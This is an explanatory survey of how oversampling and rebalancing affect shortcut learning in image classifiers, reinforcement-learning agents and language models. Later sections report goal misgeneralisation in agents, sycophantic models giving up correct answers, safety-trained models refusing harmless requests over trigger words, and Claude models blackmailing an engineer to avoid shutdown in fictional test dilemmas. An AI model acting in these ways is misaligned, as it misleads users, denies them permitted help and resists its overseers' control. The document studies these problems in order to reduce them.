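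Alavi shows that errors can move in this way even if the model doesn't come to rely more on the second shortcut. In the simplest version of the theory, the core feature and each shortcut add to the log-odds of the right label when they point to it and subtract from them when they don't. The amount added or subtracted is $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$ for a feature that agrees with the label in a fraction $\rho$ of training examples.

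Suppose the core feature is right 88% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 90%. Their contributions are 2.0, 2.9 and 2.2. The table gives the total for images where the core feature points to the right label. The classifier is right if the total is positive.

| What misleads | Before | After making the watermark uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| Watermark | 2.7 | 4.9 |
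| Background | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Both | −3.1 | −1.0 |

Images with a misleading background go from being classified correctly to being misclassified. The background contributes the same amount in both columns, but the watermark had been cancelling most of its effect. Alavi makes the watermark uninformative by editing images. In this model, balancing the watermark across labels would have the same effect, because the shortcuts are independent of each other given the label.

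The worst row still improves, from −3.1 to −1.0. Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as training removes more shortcuts, if the groups cover every combination of them. Results for the worst group alone would show steady progress even when separate results for each shortcut would show one gap closing and another widening.

In tests on bird photographs with both watermark and background shortcuts, removing one shortcut lowered accuracy on images where only the other was misleading, as expected. Removing the watermark shortcut lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% with both shortcuts to 85.8% without the watermark shortcut, 93.4% without the background shortcut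 and 98.2% without either.

The effect was much larger in another test, in which Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts to photographs of cats and dogs and then removed four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the four remaining shortcuts were misleading.

These experiments used exact edits, which are rarely available outside a benchmark. Just Train Twice had the same problem on UrbanCars, where it closed the gap for unusual backgrounds but widened the gap for unusual objects to 16.4 points. Balancing every combination of both shortcuts would avoid this, but it requires knowing about both. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a test for known shortcuts does not show whether a model has switched to an unknown one.

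### Patterns learned from a handful of examples

Oversampling could also lead a model to learn a shortcut that was previously too rare to matter. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a small artificial pattern to a few training images of one class. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often it substantially raised the predicted probability of that class. With a strong pattern of random noise, one to three altered images among 50,000 or more training images were enough for a clear effect.

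They repeated the test with natural scenes. They removed every training image of a given setting, such as autumn, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, restoring ten such images significantly increased how often the network mistook other objects in that setting for that kind of object.

Ordinary test accuracy barely changed in the experiments with artificial patterns, because few test images contain a given accidental pattern. Weight decay and random noise in the input images reduced the effect but did not remove it, with little loss of accuracy. Clipping the gradients, which limits the size of each training step, helped only when it also lowered accuracy.

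The researchers did not test repeated copies, but there is a clear reason to worry about them. A detail found in only one photograph of a waterbird on land appears in one in 4,795 draws in ordinary training and one in 224 after group balancing. If that detail is a red boat, the network may start to treat red boats as evidence of waterbirds. Group balancing does not prevent this, because it equalises only backgrounds. The standard test set would probably not reveal the problem.

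### Moving to another hospital

The same score from a balanced model can also correspond to different risks in different places. Suppose a disease affects 2% of a certain group of patients at the hospital that supplied the training data and 10% of the same group at a second hospital. If the X-rays otherwise look alike, a balanced score of 72% corresponds to a risk of about 5% at the first hospital and 22% at the second. Each hospital can correct for this if it knows its own rates, but differences in scanners, patients and diagnostic habits are harder to correct for.

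Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether gains in fairness carry over to data from other sources. They studied radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology images, including six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. Correcting demographic shortcuts closed the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the corrected models were often no longer the fairest on data from elsewhere. Models whose features carried less demographic information tended to be fairer there. An engineer who balances one hospital's data therefore needs labelled images from any other hospital that will use the model, to check whether the gain holds there.

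Even at the original hospital, the accuracy gap between groups can narrow even though both groups do worse. If accuracy falls from 85% to 78% in one group and from 70% to 68% in another, the gap narrows from 15 points to 10. Group DRO can cause this when it concentrates on a group that training can't improve much.

The 2023 benchmark gives some reason to expect this with X-rays. On MIMIC-CXR, 15 of the 16 other methods in its main results had lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, mostly by one or two points. If any of those 15 narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups, it must have lowered the best group's accuracy even more.

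Models may transfer better to new data when trained on newly generated images than on repeated old ones. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used diffusion models to add synthetic images of under-represented conditions and groups, and reported that this improved fairness on data that differed from the training set. This fits the evidence that new combinations help more than copies.

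### When the shift is intended

Supporters of rebalancing can reply that some of these changes are intended. If missing a tumour is much worse than an unnecessary referral, a model should raise more false alarms. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues agree that a missed case can be worse than a false alarm, and note that treating everyone whose risk is at least 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. In general, a risk cutoff of $t$ implies that one missed case is as bad as $(1-t)/t$ false alarms.

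By this standard, group balancing on CelebA treats missing one blond man as being as bad as 48 false alarms, and missing one blond woman as being as bad as about three. These ratios come from the number of photographs in each group rather than from anyone's choice, and adding more pictures of dark-haired men would change the first ratio. An engineer who wants a ratio of nine can give positive examples nine times their weight in the original data, however rare they are, or train normally and use a cutoff of 10%.

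The reply is therefore sound when someone has chosen the ratio deliberately and the model only has to give a yes-or-no answer. It is also sound when the rare pairing will be more common in use than in training, because the balanced proportions may then be closer to the real ones. It fails when a doctor or patient reads the score as a risk. Telling a woman with a 10% chance of cancer that her chance is 32% does not help her, even if everyone agrees that missing a tumour is worse than an unnecessary operation.

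The clinical studies also show that moving the cutoff usually works as well as balancing the classes. This doesn't hold for strong shortcuts, because a single cutoff cannot change which examples a model ranks highest. When Matton and colleagues reversed a shortcut at test time, language models trained on skewed data usually ranked incorrect maths solutions above correct ones.

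## Do the remedies carry over to trained agents and language models?

Rare pairings cause similar failures in agents, programs that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. Suppose an agent controls a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. An agent that has learned to go to the corner will still get there skilfully when the cheese is somewhere else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's abilities carry over but it pursues the wrong goal. The cheese is the core feature, the corner is the shortcut, and a maze with the cheese elsewhere is the rare pairing.

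### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

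Training doesn't have to include every position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level. The agent then collected coins anywhere in the level, including places where none had appeared during training. Mazes were harder, since the agent in Langosco and colleagues' experiment kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

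If two features always appear together in training, an agent cannot learn from the reward which one matters. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Reweighting the training levels could not have changed this, because the target was a yellow line in all of them.

### Why rare levels barely affect average reward

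*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why a few rare levels may not be enough. It calls a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the shortcut perfectly and still fall short of the best possible reward by more than some amount $C$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share when the agent is in use.

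Suppose the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of levels are distinguishing. An agent that plays ordinary levels perfectly but ignores the cheese in distinguishing ones loses at most $\alpha$ reward per level on average, which is at most 0.01 if 1% of levels are distinguishing. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so it may leave such a small loss uncorrected.

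By their theorem about ordinary training, if training guarantees only an average reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some agent meets the guarantee and yet pursues the shortcut perfectly in use, where its average reward is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible. With $\beta=1$ and $C=0.5$, an agent that lost at most a hundredth of a point in training loses more than half a point in use. The theorem shows that such an agent is possible, but not that training will produce it.

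The alternative is to train on regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent earns there. For an agent $\pi$ in level $\theta$, with $V$ for expected reward,

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

The aim is to minimize the agent's highest regret on any level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any agent whose highest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum earns an average reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible when deployed, however common distinguishing levels become.

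When agents can see the whole level, some agent can play every level perfectly, with zero regret on each. An agent within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels.

Regret-based training resembles Group DRO but avoids one of its weaknesses. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, no agent can earn any reward. A method that concentrates on the lowest reward would keep training on that maze, while one that concentrates on regret would not, because the maze's regret is zero. Słowik and Bottou similarly advise comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable for that group.

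### An adversary that oversamples the right levels

In practice, a second program, the adversary, chooses the training levels. The simpler of two versions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested alternates between two steps:

1. Generate new levels in the usual proportions, let the agent play them without learning, and estimate its regret on each. Keep the levels with the highest regret in a store of fixed size.
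2. Draw levels from the store, train the agent on them, and update the regret estimates.

If the mouse runs to an empty corner, its regret on that maze is high, so the maze enters the store and the agent plays it repeatedly. Once the agent finds the cheese there, the regret falls and other mazes take its place. The adversary therefore oversamples rare pairings without anyone labeling them, and repeats them less when repetition is no longer useful. The game can also keep generating new mazes, which is an advantage over an engineer with 56 photographs of waterbirds on land.

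The more advanced version also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

The researchers compared both versions with ordinary training in three grid games. In one game, where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training failed until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. At 1%, every regret-based method they tested trained agents to go to the cheese, and some still did at lower percentages. In a second game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, ordinary training succeeded at 1%.

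In the third game, the advanced adversary did worse than ordinary training because its estimates of regret were too low. The agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that values keys for their own sake wastes time. The adversary estimated the best possible reward in a level from the highest score the agent had achieved there. With only 3 chests in a distinguishing level, the agent rarely got a high score by luck, so the adversary underestimated the regret.

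When the researchers gave the advanced adversary each level's true best score, calculated by a separate program, it avoided goal misgeneralisation in all three games, even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When no training levels were distinguishing, it succeeded only if its random changes could create some.

Both the theory and the experiments assume that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels and that the agent can train on those levels. The first assumption is strong outside games, because people usually design a reward with common situations in mind. Suppose a programming error rewarded the mouse for circling a wall in a few mazes. Those mazes would have high regret, so the adversary would oversample them until the mouse learned to circle the wall.

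### Balancing a language model's data or averaging its answers

In their experiments planting shortcuts in language models, Matton and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no retraining. In the maths task, the user's closing sentence called the solution correct or incorrect, or expressed uncertainty. In the skewed training data, the "incorrect" sentence followed 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the right ones. The remaining right solutions were split evenly between the other two sentences, as were the remaining wrong ones. The user's uncertainty therefore predicted a right solution as strongly as the user's approval did.

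Fine-tuning on balanced data requires labelled examples and access to the model's weights. Matton and colleagues' main proposal needs neither, because it corrects the model's answers while the model is in use. For each maths solution, a program makes three versions that differ only in the opinion sentence. The model grades all three, and the method averages the probabilities. For the biographies, where gender is the shortcut, another language model rewrites each one to be about a man or a woman.

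The opinion sentence shifts a perfect learner's score by +2.94 or −2.94, according to the log-odds formula. If the mathematics alone implies a 50% chance that a solution is right, the three grades are 95%, 95% and 5%, which average 65%. For solutions with chances of 27% and 73%, the averages are 59% and 70%. Equal averaging ranks the solutions correctly but narrows the range of probabilities and puts most of them above 50%.

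Better weights would also correct the probabilities. In the 50% example, a weight of one half on the "incorrect" version and one quarter on each of the others gives 50% again. In theory, an engineer can estimate these weights from the probability the model assigns to each version of the text, but only if the model has learned to predict its training texts as well as their labels. The table gives AUROC, averaged over six models, on test data with the shortcut reversed.

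| Method | Maths, trained on labels only | Biographies, labels only | Maths, trained on all text | Biographies, all text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.077 | 0.378 | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Equal averaging | 0.676 | 0.945 | 0.700 | 0.913 |
| Weighted averaging | 0.654 | 0.814 | 0.745 | 0.930 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 | 0.688 | 0.938 |

Averaging comes close to balanced fine-tuning except on maths when the models learned only the labels. In theory, equal averaging should rank solutions as well as a perfect learner that ignores the user's opinion. Its shortfall on maths suggests that the models learned less maths because the opinion sentence was such an easy guide. With a milder skew of 75%, equal averaging scored 0.796 and balanced fine-tuning 0.790, which supports this explanation.

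Averaging also has drawbacks. With a 50% cutoff, the equally averaged grades were right for only 52% of the maths solutions, compared with 71.5% after balanced fine-tuning. Averaging discards useful information if the shortcut still holds in use. On test data with the same skew as the training data, it lowered AUROC on maths from 0.964 to 0.676. It also requires someone to know what the shortcut is and be able to edit it.

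### Agreement with a mistaken user

The same six models already favoured the user's opinion before any fine-tuning, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. On the reversed maths data they scored 0.113, and equal averaging raised the score to 0.609.

Sycophancy may come from a skew in what training rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences increases agreement with the user when answers that agree are over-represented among highly rewarded answers. A user's mistaken claim is then rarely paired with a correct answer that contradicts it.

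*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 open models at different stages of training. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, largely did not drop a correct answer when the user objected, but every model with further training sometimes did. When the objection named another answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as weakly held ones. The log-odds formula doesn't predict this, because a constant shift should overturn weakly held answers first. These models may have learned something closer to a rule for responding to objections.

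An early attempt to correct sycophancy balanced the groups with newly written examples. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, turned examples from 17 public language datasets into true and false claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added a user who agreed or disagreed with each claim, independently of whether it was true.

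Google's Flan-PaLM models, after fine-tuning on this data, repeated the user's opinion 4.7 to 10.0% less often on questions without a correct answer, such as political ones. The test also included false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the fine-tuning, all but the smallest model rejected almost all of these when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user agreed with them. Afterwards, the larger models rejected nearly all of them whatever the user thought.

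The method worked only for claims the model could already judge. If a model cannot tell whether a claim is true, the right response to the user looks random to it, and it may learn to answer at random. Wei and colleagues therefore removed the claims each model got wrong when the user gave no opinion. Without this filter, a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically. Even with it, the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, accepted the false sums every time after fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that this model had mostly guessed the answers to the claims that were kept.

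The false sums are also an incomplete test, because a model that disagreed with everything would get a perfect score. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) later measured whether models still accept valid corrections. Models answered 1,000 questions wrongly, and a user then tentatively suggested the right answer. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data accepted 27.4–46.7% of these suggestions, while models trained to reason about the suggestion accepted 64.8–79.6%.

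Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether training on both kinds of case solves this. They took four open models and four question sets, and measured two rates:

- how often a model abandoned a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one
- how often it corrected a wrong answer after receiving a note with relevant evidence

Before any correction, the average rate of abandoning right answers ranged from 17% to 74%, depending on the model.

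Training a model only to stand firm often made it ignore evidence too. For Llama 3.1 on a fact-checking set, this training reduced unjustified changes of answer by 32.9 points, but it also reduced justified ones by 53.7 points. One would expect this, because the right response to a challenge in the training data was always to keep the answer. When the training data also included cases where the model should change its answer, unjustified changes fell by 26.4 points and justified ones rose slightly.

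That is a clear improvement, but joint training failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Most of those failures involved models that were already fairly good at one of the two behaviours or had few spare parameters, though the pattern is not consistent. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both kinds of change, which may explain why training one affects the other.

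*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the measured trade-off also depends on how much a model can write before it answers. A model with room to reason can find its own mistake after a challenge that contains no information, such as "are you sure?", so changing its answer is not always sycophantic.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Safety training can create a similar shortcut. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which often contain words such as "kill" or "steal". If those words rarely appear in harmless requests during training, the model may refuse someone who asks how to kill a computer process.

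*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used 256 harmful requests to make five training sets, one for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each set, only the responses to requests containing that word, about 51 of them, included a statement of refusal. The other responses only explained the problem with the request. Each model became less likely to answer harmless requests containing its word, while its responses to requests containing the other words hardly changed.

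The remedy is to add harmless requests that share the alarming features to the training data. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, asked GPT-4o to remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless requests before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone.

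They then compared two ways of adding harmless examples to the training data, one using about 22,000 general requests and the other using 248 of the matched ones. The table gives percentages for the same Llama model.

| Training data | Refused: everyday requests | Refused: database tasks | Refused: harmless requests that look harmful | Answered: harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5.0 | 0.8 | 16.8 | 85.7 |
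| Refusals and general requests | 57.2 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 1.4 |
| Refusals and matched requests | 21.1 | 5.4 | 59.2 | 8.0 |

A small number of matched examples reduced needless refusals far more than a large number of general ones. This supports the view that the pairing matters rather than the overall share of harmless requests. But needless refusals remained well above their original level, although Xue and colleagues write that these refusals fell below it. Compliance with harmful requests also rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Rewriting the harmless requests to be less like the harmful ones increased needless refusals and reduced harmful answers. The study detected refusals by looking for standard phrases, so it could have missed refusals with unusual wording and counted evasive replies as answers.

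In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report fewer needless refusals without this drawback. They used language models to write about 16,000 harmless requests that look harmful, across 44 topics. The training responses help with the safe reading of a request and explain what would be unsafe. Adding 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general ones raised Llama 3's score on harmless requests from 57.4% to 98.8% on their own test and from 44.6% to 64.7% on an independent one. Its scores on four tests with harmful requests stayed the same or rose slightly.

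The scoring may overstate this result, because a safe partial answer counts as a success for harmful and harmless requests alike. A model that gave one every time would score 100% on both, and the training responses follow this pattern. The results therefore show that the models became more helpful without giving dangerous answers, but not that they learned to tell the two kinds of request apart.

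### The cost of repeated text in pretraining

These language-model remedies mostly add new text. Repeating old text during pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text, can harm the model's performance. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mostly unique text and repeated a small part of it many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it filled a tenth of training, made an 800-million-parameter model perform like one half its size. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage is worst when a model can memorise the repeated text but needs much of its capacity to do so.

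An engineer who oversampled a rare kind of text from 0.1% to 10% of the training data would be doing the same thing. The loss of general ability might be worthwhile if the model handled the rare cases much better, but the experiment did not measure that.

Repeating a whole dataset a few times does much less harm. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes over the same data were almost as good as new data, and that further passes helped less and less. Repetition is therefore most harmful when nearly all of it falls on a small part of the data, as in strong oversampling.

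### Training on cases like the test

New examples can also be too narrow. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an AI system can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, so it included few examples that combined an ethical dilemma with the power to act.

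The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses that avoided the unethical option. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so it made the tests less useful for detecting the misbehaviour that remained.

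In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. A model trained on just 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations did as well on the tests as one trained on about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and it did better in the audits.

The quality of the advice contributed to this result at least as much as the choice of situations. A model had rewritten the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, misbehaviour on the tests was 19%, barely better than before training.

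A simpler change isolates the missing combination better. The researchers took existing training conversations with harmful requests and, without changing the requests, added descriptions of tools and made the background instructions more varied. Mixing these conversations into training made misbehaviour on the dilemma tests fall faster, by a small but significant amount, even though the tools were never useful for answering the requests.
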